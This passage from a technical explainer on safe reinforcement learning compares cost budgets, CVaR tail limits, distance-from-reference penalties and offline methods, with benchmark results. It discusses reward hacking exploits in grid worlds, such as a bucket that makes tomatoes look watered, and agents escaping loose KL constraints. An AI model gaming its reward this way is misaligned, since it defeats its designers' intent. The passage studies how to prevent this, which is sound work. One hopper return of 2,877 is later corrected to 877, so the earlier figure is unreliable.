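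For glucose, penalising the difference in actions prevented the disaster but did slightly worse than leaving the reference policy alone. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward for glucose and 84% for traffic, but only 11% for the pandemic. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best λ, which a designer with only a proxy cannot do. However, the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of λ than the action penalty.

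### When the reference is not safe enough

A divergence measures difference in either direction. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy spends 1% of its steps in the yard.

| Route | Return | Share of steps in the yard | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 8 | 2% | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| C | 10 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Route A never enters the yard and route B spends twice as long there as the reference policy, yet their χ² divergences from the reference are equal. By KL divergence, the safe route A is more than twice as far from the reference as the dangerous route B. Subtracting λ√χ² from the return gives 6 − 0.1λ for A, 8 − 0.1λ for B and 10 for C, so B scores higher than A, and C scores higher than both, at every λ. Route C's divergence is zero even if the reference policy spends exactly one step in the yard on every trip, because occupancy measures do not depend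 on how visits cluster.

The penalty also pushes a safe robot towards danger during training. Laidlaw and colleagues' reward deducts about 10λ from a robot on route A for each step outside the yard and nothing for a step inside it. It deducts 19.9λ from a robot on route B for each step inside the yard and 9.9λ for each step outside. The robot on route A therefore has as strong an incentive to enter the yard as the robot on route B has to leave it.

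A cap can correct this if the designer knows which states are unsafe. *Safe and Efficient*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, describes an agent that imitates an expert as closely as possible while keeping its share of time in each unsafe state within a limit τ. If the reference spends 1% of its steps in the yard and the limit for the whole yard is 0.5%, the robot's closest permitted policy still spends the full 0.5% there.

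### A test with three policies

A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent the improvements the designer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested for this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026), using four grid worlds that each offer a way to collect unearned reward. In Box Moving, a button gives the agent 5 points but leads it to move a box the wrong way. In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10.

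The researchers compared three policies in each world. The reference policy learned in a version without the exploit and was then frozen. The hacking policy trained on the observed reward, and the intended policy trained on the true reward. The researchers scored each policy by its observed return minus λ times its divergence from the reference policy, and checked whether any positive λ ranked the intended policy first. They repeated this with 10 random seeds. The policies were derived from estimated action values, so the researchers tried two ways of turning these values into probabilities. One gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, and the other takes a random action 5% of the time and the highest-valued action otherwise.

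| Action choice and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded probabilities, √χ² | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Graded probabilities, KL | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% random, √χ² | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% random, KL | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A suitable λ may not exist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the observed returns are 5 for the frozen policy, 8 for the intended one and 20 for the hacking one, and the intended policy is at a distance of 1 from the frozen one. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if λ is below 3. The hacking policy's observed return is 12 higher than the intended policy's, and a λ below 3 can offset that only if the hacking policy's distance from the frozen one is greater than 5. If the hack yields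 a high observed return and requires only a small change in behaviour, no λ works.

Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policy on the regularised objective, so the existence of a suitable λ is only weak evidence of how training would turn out. The best policy under that objective could be a fourth one, which might improve on the frozen policy without matching the intended one. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees no more than such an improvement. In their tomato-watering experiment, the occupancy χ² penalty raised the true reward from the reference policy's 5.86 to 9.17, compared with 8.54 for training on the true reward. Even a favourable test result would not establish how training would turn out, since the required λ may differ between seeds and training might find a hack with a higher reward than the one in the comparison. The large effect of the action rule in Absent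 Supervisor and Box Moving also suggests that the counts depend on how randomly the policies act.

Opryshko and colleagues instead propose a method with no distance penalty. It predicts how the policy would change if the agent learned from a new experience, and discards the experience if the changed policy would be worse by the agent's current estimates. It performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four worlds, but it needs initial data free of hacking.

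### Learning from recordings

If visiting dangerous states during training is unacceptable, an agent can learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings. The recordings then act as the reference. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, start from the linear program for occupancy measures and subtract a penalty for moving away from the recorded distribution d_D. The unknowns are the corrections

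w(s,a) = d(s,a) / d_D(s,a)

where d is the occupancy measure of the new policy. If the recordings spend 1% of their steps in the yard and the new policy should spend 0.5%, the corrections there average 0.5. The estimated cost of the new policy is the average of w(s,a)c(s,a) over the recordings, so nobody has to run it.

A policy that meets the cost limit according to recorded data may exceed it in use, because the optimiser searches many policies and tends to pick those whose cost the data underestimates. Errors in estimated reward do less harm because the algorithm mostly uses reward to rank actions, whereas a cost limit depends on the actual value. COptiDICE therefore applies the limit to an upper estimate of the cost. To compute this estimate, it gives more weight to high-cost samples, while keeping the reweighted data within a set distance of the original data and consistent with the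 flow of visits between states.

Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the recorded behaviour had a cost of 0.11, only COptiDICE generally met the limit. The other methods exceeded it because they stayed close to the recorded behaviour. With very few recordings, COptiDICE's caution reduced the reward.

Later methods in this family earn more reward by ignoring how an update changes the estimated value of the next state, an approximation known as a semi-gradient. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the resulting weights correct only the choice of actions and no longer the distribution of states. Suppose the recorded robot turns towards the yard on 5% of trips and then spends 20 steps there, and the new policy turns on 10% of trips but behaves the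 same way inside. The weight for the turn is 2, but the weights inside the yard are all 1, so the estimated cost stays at 1 step per trip although the true cost is 2.

The CORSDICE algorithm estimates a second correction, for the states, and multiplies it by the first. In a test of return estimates on three simulated robots, this reduced the typical error from 88–112 to 9–26. CORSDICE was the only method to stay within the cost limit on all 38 offline safety tasks. COptiDICE's average cost was 1.5 to 1.8 times the limit in the three groups of tasks. Imitating the safe recordings also met the limit on average in each group, but its normalised rewards were lower, at 0.35, 0.49 and 0.45, compared with 0.40, 0.54 and 0.62 for CORSDICE.

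COptiDICE and similar methods can also fail to specify an action in some recorded states. If the planned policy never visits a state, the corrections may be zero for every action there, so they do not determine what the robot should do if a disturbance puts it in that state. Some methods then choose an action at random, which could be disastrous next to the yard. Kim and colleagues avoid this because their action weights can never all be zero in the same state.

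Much of the older theory for offline learning assumes that the recordings cover everything any policy might do, which for safe learning would mean recording every kind of accident. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the recordings cover what the best permitted policy does. They prove that the possible violation of the limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

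### Estimating where a policy goes

All these methods depend on knowing the shares, but in a large state space the agent may never visit the same state twice. For small problems, Wolf and colleagues count visits in sample runs, discounting later visits. Because the runs are finite, they leave out some of the total weight, which is 37% for a run of 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rare states are hard to count however long the runs are. For example, if the reference is route C, a batch of sample trips may contain no visit to the yard. A later policy that enters the yard would then have an infinite estimated divergence from the reference, even though the reference also goes there.

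In continuous spaces, Qin and colleagues estimate the density of visits by spreading each visit over the surrounding area with a smooth curve called a kernel and adding up the curves. If the curve is a metre wide, driving just outside the yard partly counts as driving inside it. The number of samples required also grows quickly with the number of variables. Their simulated electric motor has six variables, and dividing each into ten intervals gives a million cells. They limited the density of only one variable, temperature, which was enough to express the danger of overheating.

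If the designer has an exact model of the system, sampling may be unnecessary. Chen and Ames calculate the density at a given point by following the motion backwards to where it started, then forwards again while tracking how neighbouring paths spread out or bunch together. The density rises where paths bunch together.

Reusing old data saves samples but introduces a different error. The SEMDICE paper by Lee and colleagues notes that exploration methods often estimate the spread of visited states from all their stored experience, which describes a mixture of past policies instead of the present one. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each episode by a product of ratios, one per step, of the new action probability to the old one. In the corridor example, each ratio is 1.1 for a move right and 0.9 for a move left. The average squared weight is 1.01 per step, which compounds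 to 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. An estimate from 21,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps is then roughly as precise as one from a single new episode. SEMDICE and COptiDICE avoid the long product by estimating the ratio of state shares directly, but only for states that appear in the data.

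## Choosing between expected-cost limits, tail limits and distribution matching

The table gives the route that each rule selects if the delivery robot has to take the same route on every trip.

| Rule | Setting | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty per step in the yard | below 4 | C | 10 |
| Fixed penalty per step in the yard | above 4 | A | 6 |
| Limit on mean cost | 0.5 | A | 6 |
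| Limit on mean cost | 2 | C | 10 |
| Limit on expected future cost in every state | 0.1 | A | 6 |
| Limit on CVaR_0.5 | 2 | C | 10 |
| Limit on CVaR_0.1 | 2 | B | 8 |
| Closest match to a target share of time in the yard | 0.1% | A | 6 |
| Penalty for distance from a reference that spends 1% of its time in the yard | any | C | 10 |

Only the limit on the worst tenth of trips makes the robot choose route B. If the robot may randomise, it can take routes A and C equally often, which matches B's return of 8 and meets the mean limit of 0.5, but its bad trips are as long as C's.

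### What the occupancy measure determines

Expected cost is a weighted sum of the shares in the occupancy measure μ. Each policy's μ can be treated as a point with one coordinate for every state-action pair. Fan and colleagues note that in a finite MDP, the achievable points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. All points with an expected cost of exactly d lie on a plane, so a CMDP budget of d cuts the polytope along that plane and keeps the side where expected cost is at most d.

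Distribution matching keeps a policy's μ close to that of a reference policy. With the χ² divergence, the permitted region is an ellipsoid centred on the reference μ, and it is thinnest in the directions of states that the reference policy rarely visits. If √χ² may be at most 0.1, the yard's share of time can rise from 1% to about 2%, but a share of 0.01% can rise only to about 0.11%. The plane set by an expected-cost limit blocks only movement towards higher cost, while the ellipsoid restricts movement in every direction, including harmless ones.

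μ does not determine the CVaR of the episode cost, because policies with the same μ can have cost distributions with different tails. Suppose the robot chooses between the road and the yard at each of 100 steps and nothing else changes, so that there is one state with two actions.

| Policy | Chance of being in the yard at each step | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the 100 steps at random before the trip and enter the yard for that step only | 1% | 1 | 1 |
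| Enter the yard with probability 1% at each step, independently | 1% | 1 | 3.0 |
| On 5% of trips, pick one of five blocks of 20 steps and spend it in the yard | 1% | 1 | 10 |

All three policies have the same chance of being in the yard at every step, so they have the same μ for any discount factor. Their CVaRs are 1, 3.0 and 10, so CVaR is not a function of μ. An expected-cost budget, a cap on visits and a penalty for distance from a reference all treat the three policies alike. The last policy has the same distribution of costs as route C.

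This proof relies on memory, since the first and last policies have to remember what they picked. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure in the same finite environment also produce the same distribution of episodes. The occupancy measure gives a memoryless policy's action probabilities, which determine the probability of every episode. For memoryless policies, the complete μ therefore determines CVaR, although the share of time in danger alone does not. But a designer who cares about the tail can rarely ignore policies with memory, because the best policy for a tail measure may depend on the history (Carpin, Chow and Pavone, 2016, *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*).

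A tail limit also lacks the convexity that makes expected-cost budgets easy to handle. Mixing two permitted policies can break a tail limit, which cannot happen with an expected-cost budget. For example, a policy that spends two steps in the yard on every trip has a CVaR_0.1 of 2, and so does one that spends 20 steps there on 1% of trips and none on the rest. Both meet a limit of 2, but if the robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them, its CVaR_0.1 is 2.9.

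### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Both problems become manageable if the state includes the cost so far, z. The share of trips that end at each value of z is the probability distribution of the episode cost, so the occupancy measure over this larger state determines CVaR. In the example, the last policy ends 5% of its trips at z = 20, while the first ends every trip at z = 1. For a fixed threshold t, the expected excess over t is a weighted sum of these shares, so a limit on it is again a linear constraint.

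*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) builds a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of taking each action in each state at each accumulated cost. Carpin and colleagues instead search for the threshold and these probabilities together, which gives a harder problem containing products of unknowns. They tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target by a deadline and was more likely to fail the faster it moved. The resulting policy was less likely to miss the deadline, and the calculation also gave the full distribution of costs.

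The drawback is that counting costly steps makes the problem much larger. On the 100 × 100 grid, counting up to 100 of them raises the number of unknowns from 40,000 to about four million. Costs that are not whole numbers also require rounding.

The running cost is useful in other methods too. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance whether the remaining budget is enough to finish an episode safely, and removes any action for which it is not. In distribution matching, including z reveals clustered visits. If the reference spends exactly one step in the yard on every trip, it never reaches z = 20, so including z raises route C's χ² divergence from the reference from zero to infinity.

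### Using a strict average instead

A designer who doesn't want to enlarge the state can set a very strict limit on the mean. Costs are never negative, so CVaR_0.1 is at most ten times the mean, and a mean limit of 0.2 guarantees a CVaR_0.1 of at most 2. But the best return under that mean limit is 6.8, while a direct limit on CVaR_0.1 allows route B, which has a return of 8.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, applies the same idea to the probability of ever leaving the safe set. To keep that probability below δ over T+1 steps, the designer charges 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe step, gives a credit of δ/(T+1) for each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this is equivalent to the averaged test of Paternain and colleagues. With discounting, the guarantee can fail by an amount of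 order δT(1−γ), because late violations count for less. The remedy is to replace δ/(T+1) with

δγ^T(1−γ) / (1−γ^(T+1))

For 100 steps with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the permitted share of unsafe steps from 0.05% to about 0.03%.

### What each method needs from its designer

| Method | What the designer supplies | Dangers nobody listed | Room to improve on known behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
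| Limit on mean cost | A list of dangers and a budget | No protection | Anything within the budget |
| Limit on CVaR | A list, a budget and a tail fraction | No protection | Anything within the tail limit |
| Matching a target | A desired share of time for each state | Protection only if the target happens to give them a small share | None beyond the target, unless training also includes a reward |
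| Staying near a trusted policy | The policy or recordings of it, and a permitted distance | Protection if the trusted policy avoids them | Limited by the distance |

If the trusted policy is route A, routes B and C both have an infinite χ² divergence from it. The robot would then stay on route A, with a return of 6, even if the manager would accept two steps in the yard per trip.

The protection against unlisted dangers can be worth that loss. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an agent with three states. It earns nothing in the starting state, loses 1 in an intermediate state, and earns a large reward at the goal before returning to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent waits 100 steps on average before it can leave the start. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate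 state a reward of 1, because it is on the way to the goal. Staying there for ever appears to earn 1 per step, compared with 0.21 for completing rounds, so the agent stays and its true reward drops to −1 per step. Geometrically, a small change in the reward's direction has moved the best point to a distant corner of the solid.

A cost budget prevents this only if someone has listed the intermediate state as a danger. Keeping the agent near a reference policy that completes rounds prevents it without such a list. The policy that gets stuck has a √χ² of about 10, so subtracting λ√χ² from the average reward rules it out for any λ above 0.08. The example is an easy case for the method, because the reference policy is already the best one.

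Designers often have only recordings of trusted behaviour, and train a model to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns against relying on closeness to such a model. If an outcome is impossible under the base policy, it stays impossible for any agent whose KL divergence from that policy is finite. But a learned imitator may give a small probability to things that people never do. Suppose it gives driving off the loading dock a one-in-a-million chance per trip. An agent that raises this chance to 5% increases its KL divergence from the imitator by only about 0.5. If the imitator's probability were one in a trillion, the increase would still be only about 1.2. According to the paper, the KL limit that would be safe grows extremely slowly with more training data, and any simple event without precedent may give the agent an opportunity to switch to maximising its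 reward.

Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse. A limit of 5% lets the agent move 5% of its probability to whatever earns the most reward, even if the trusted policy never does it and the imitation of that policy is perfect.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" of designing a reward function to specifying constraints and weights. The loading dock example supports this objection, since no budget or tail fraction helps if the dock has a cost of zero. Learning the cost from people does not remove the difficulty either, because the learned cost may be too low. Li and colleagues measured how far several learned cost distributions were from the true one and found that closer distributions were associated with policies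 that met the true limit more accurately.

But somebody must also specify a reference policy by choosing whose behaviour to copy, under what conditions and how closely. Setting the strength of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty requires some information about the true reward. Trusted behaviour may itself be unsafe, and *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) observes that an agent matching an expert's occupancy measure will visit high-cost states as often as the expert does.

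A list of dangerous states is useful even if it omits some. If the designer forgets to list the dock, a limit on the robot's time in the yard still works in the yard, and an inspector can count the robot's visits. Recordings of drivers can cover the dock, but matching them may also keep the robot off harmless shortcuts. There is good reason to use both a partial list and a decent set of recordings, because they cover different mistakes.

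### Combining the methods

The simplest combination is a cost budget and a limit on the distance from a reference. The method of Wolf and colleagues can enforce either limit by subtracting a multiple of the squared violation from the objective, and it extends to several constraints at once. Unlike the usual Lagrangian proof, their proof can cover a budget of zero because it requires only that at least one policy meets the limits. The trained policy only nearly meets them.

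*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that keeps the expected cost fully within its limit, rather than nearly within it. The algorithm solves a slightly stricter problem, which leaves a margin for estimation errors. Halving the permitted shortfall in the objective takes about four times as many samples, compared with 32 times for an earlier algorithm that achieved zero violation in ordinary CMDPs. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, single trips can still go over it.

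If the reference policy exceeds the budget, the algorithm must put either matching that policy or meeting the budget first. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that repeatedly increases the return, reduces the distance to the reference policy, and then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the constraints. Because the constraints come last, the agent can learn from drivers who cut through the yard without doing so itself. On five control tasks, the algorithm had a tenth as many violations as earlier methods and 40% more reward on average.

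*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) trains a policy to reduce the KL divergence from the occupancy measure of good trajectories and increase the divergence from that of bad ones. Labelling whole trajectories by their total cost gives the training some information about the tail of the cost distribution.

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes penalties based on how far visits would have to move to match a safer distribution. Unlike χ² and KL, this distance can stay finite when the policy visits states that the reference never does. Moving 1% of visits by half a metre gives a distance of 0.005 metres, and moving them by ten metres gives 0.1. Scaling the penalty with distance is reasonable for a new path across an open floor, but half a metre may also separate the floor from the drop. The survey describes the penalty as a soft mechanism, and the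 safety gains it reports come from small tasks with discrete states and actions.

Combining a tail limit with a distance penalty is harder. Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the occupancy measure, which is easy to combine with other occupancy limits but captures the worst steps rather than the worst trips. To limit the worst trips, the designer has to add the cost accumulated so far to the state and record it in the reference data too. For a fixed threshold, the tail limit is then a linear constraint on occupancy over this enlarged state, and the χ² limit defines an ellipsoid in the same space. The weak point is the data, because recordings of a careful driver contain very few of the high-cost trips that matter for the tail limit.

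### What the experiments compare

No published experiment appears to compare mean limits, tail limits and distribution matching on the same tasks, but recent experiments compare the first two. In *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on an algorithm that takes tail risk into account, 18 of 175 trained policies met their budget on average but had a CVaR above it.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests whether tail limits can fix this without losing reward. It calls a policy tail-safe if its CVaR_0.1 is within the budget of 25 costly steps per episode. Its algorithm, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted average of the worst quarter of outcomes and explores actions whose reward and cost might be better than expected. The table compares OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean cost. Most figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes.

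| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 | OQ-SAC: return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 3,255 | 308 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,164 | 70 | 97 | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant, speed limit | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | −2.6 | 45 | 245 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| Pushing a box among hazards | 0.0 | 8 | 76 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

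The first two rows are weaker evidence for tail limits than they seem, because SAC-Lagrangian did not even meet its own limit on the mean there. Tetteh and Fleming also trained a version of OQ-SAC that differed only in penalising the mean cost. It was tail-safe in every run on the half-cheetah and the hopper, so the tail measure cannot explain the difference from SAC-Lagrangian. Lagrangian methods with a lower internal budget also produced safe policies, though in single runs.

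On the navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including a multiplier driven by CVaR and a state that included the remaining budget, but none worked. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero while CVaR_0.1 stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit works only if the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the button task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were both. In a goal-reaching task, the return stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, while CVaR_0.1 rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and CVaR_0.1 reached 397. Each setting had one training run, and the result for two hazards did not fit the trend.

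Moghimi and Ávila Pires kept nearly every episode of their car navigation task within the same budget of 25 while retaining most of the return. The failures are therefore better evidence about those algorithms and tasks than about tail limits in general.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Can the agent recover from a failure? If it cannot, use a limit that applies at every step, and count irrecoverable states as failures. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects such limits with planetary exploration and healthcare, where they have to hold during training as well. If chance makes some risk unavoidable, limit the probability of failure over the whole episode. Limits on the mean or on CVaR accept some failures by design.

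2. Does the designer know the dangers? If so, give them costs and a budget. If the list is probably incomplete, add a limit on the distance from trusted behaviour. If there is no list and nobody to copy, none of these methods can supply the missing knowledge, and the designer should look for the dangers in simulation first.

3. Are violations rare and severe? If costs build up evenly, as wear and energy use do, a limit on the mean is enough. It is also the easiest to train with because, as Wachi and colleagues note, it has the same form as the expected reward. If a few bad episodes account for most of the harm, limit the tail and include the running cost in the state. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of medical treatment with rare but severe side effects. Check early in training whether the agent produces enough episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

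4. Is there trusted behaviour to copy? Measure its cost before using it. If it exceeds the budget, give the budget priority over closeness. If the agent is supposed to do much better than the people it copies, allow a larger distance and rely more on the list of dangers.

On the delivery site, the forklift yard is a known danger, the robot can usually continue after a visit, and long stays are rare but severe. These conditions favour a limit on CVaR_0.1, and therefore route B. Recordings of human drivers would add some protection at the loading dock, but unless they include a few short crossings of the yard, route B will count as infinitely far from them.

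## Checking whether a trained policy stays out of danger

A limit on CVaR_0.1 is only a target for training. The algorithm estimates costs from limited data and may stop before it converges, so the manager of the delivery site can't assume that the trained robot meets the limit. The usual check is to freeze the policy, run it on new episodes, and record the cost and return of each one.

### What to measure

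The mean episode cost and the share of episodes within budget are the easiest figures to calculate from such records. With a budget of five steps per trip, route C scores well on both measures, and only its CVaR_0.1 of 10 shows how long its bad trips are.

A robot that never leaves its parking space beats every route on all measures of cost, so each measure needs to be reported with a return. Even the mean return can mislead. If a robot stays parked in half of its episodes and cuts through the yard for a return of 20 in the other half, its mean return is 10, the same as route C's, and half of its episodes are safe. But the safe episodes earn nothing, which shows up only in the mean return on episodes within budget.

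Cost during training matters too, at least when the agent learns on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues plot one cost rate for test episodes and another for the whole of training. *CRAX* combines the size and duration of violations in one number:

cumulative violation = (1 / dT) ∫ max( 0, Ĉ(t) − d ) dt

Here d is the budget, T the length of training and Ĉ(t) the average episode cost of the policy at time t. If the budget is 25 and the average cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and below 25 afterwards, the cumulative violation is 0.2 × 50/25 = 0.4, which means the overshoot averaged over training was 40% of the budget. Because Ĉ(t) is an average, a few episodes with very high costs may have little effect on this measure.

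*CRAX* compares the training records of four constrained methods on one of its tasks, in which a humanoid robot has to walk without exceeding a speed limit. All four met the cost budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, and the fourth had barely learned to walk. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost while the policy is over budget, overshot the most, by more than the whole budget on average. However, it also learned fastest on average across all eight tasks.

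### The standard test tasks

Researchers run many of these tests on *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated robots and tasks built on OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym. Each navigation task is named after its robot, job and difficulty. In PointGoal1, for example, a simple robot called Point has to reach a series of goals at the easier level. In Button tasks the robot presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push tasks it moves a box to the goals. Depending on the task, the robot incurs costs for entering marked hazard areas or for touching pillars, fragile vases or moving objects. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit.

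An episode usually lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the usual cost budget is 25. If each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, the robot may spend 2.5% of a full-length episode in violation. That is a high limit for anything resembling an accident. Zhang and colleagues argue that in safety-critical tasks the final policy should have zero cost.

Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms, including multi-agent versions, and reported average return and cost over ten evaluation runs. Their results show that a policy can be safe without being useful. In DoggoGoal2, the harder level of a task in which a four-legged robot has to reach goals, all eight constrained algorithms had a mean cost below 4, well within budget, but none had a return above 0.3. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, had a return of 42.

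CRAX runs this kind of testing on graphics processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including new ones in which a robot must crouch under a low ceiling, keep certain legs off the ground or step between hazards on a path. On three tasks that exist in both suites, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year on the older suite. The navigation tasks are harder than those in Safety-Gymnasium, so their scores are not comparable.

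None of the seven safety methods tested in CRAX was best overall. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the cost budget in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it had the highest return among safe policies in only two. P3O met the budget in 17 and had the highest return among safe policies in eight. When the robots had to learn from camera images, returns fell and the budget became harder to meet. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a cost limit. These safety results are based on the mean cost over 128 test episodes, so a policy that met the budget may still have dangerously high costs in a few episodes.

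### Measuring the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming measured that tail for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25. The algorithms included TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with limits on the size of each policy update, and FOCOPS, a relative of CPO that needs less computation. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate CVaR_0.1.

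| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
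| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of these results is tail-safe, since the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so reporting the mean cost would have shown that they were unsafe. The exception is CPO on PointGoal1. Its mean cost of 19 is within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes contributes 13.9 of that, and the remaining episodes average less than 6. Its return is about a ninth of the best algorithms' return, so few designers would have chosen it anyway. The table therefore contains no policy that does its task well and meets the budget on average but still has a dangerous tail.

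Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks, using 38 training runs in total, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

| Constraint | Runs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gate | 13 | Predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and uses the prediction as a penalty or to switch from earning reward to avoiding violations |
| Budget in the state | 4 | Shows the agent its remaining budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent, as in Sauté RL |
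| Multiplier driven by the tail | 12 | Adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using CVaR_0.1 over the last ten training episodes, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation |
| Tail estimate for each state and action | 9 | Predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and penalises actions with a high upper tail |

None of the four methods worked, and on PointButton1 CVaR_0.1 stayed between 200 and 420. The evidence from the 38 runs is limited because each configuration was run only once. Only 17 policies, all on PointGoal1 and one of them trained without a constraint, went through a standard test after training. The others have only training logs, some of which recorded just the mean cost. The third method also had very little data to use, because the worst tenth of ten episodes is one episode.

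On running robots, by contrast, the paper's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, was tail-safe in every training run on the half-cheetah, ant and hopper, and in four of five on a two-legged walker. It was not tail-safe on average on any of the four navigation tasks. Its safety on the hopper came with a lower return than SAC-Lagrangian's, at 877 (not 2,877, as stated earlier) compared with 1,164.

Across 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on the half-cheetah and 99.5% on the walker, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. Tetteh and Fleming attribute this contrast to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

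Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of no more than 25, at least one of the ten has a cost of 25 or less, and so do the 90 episodes ranked below them. A tail-safe policy must therefore stay within budget in at least 91 of the 100 episodes, and it can't have a high return unless many of those 91 are rewarding. This doesn't explain why navigation makes it so hard to combine tail safety with a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its job.

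In their PointGoal1 test with different numbers of hazards, they also recorded how often the robot stayed within budget and how much reward it received when it did.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return on those episodes | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

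The policy trained with two hazards had the highest share of episodes within budget, but it had learned nothing useful and still had a few episodes with very high cost. With eight hazards, the safe episodes earned as much reward as those with one hazard, but only a third of episodes were safe. This fits the explanation, although single runs can't establish a trend.

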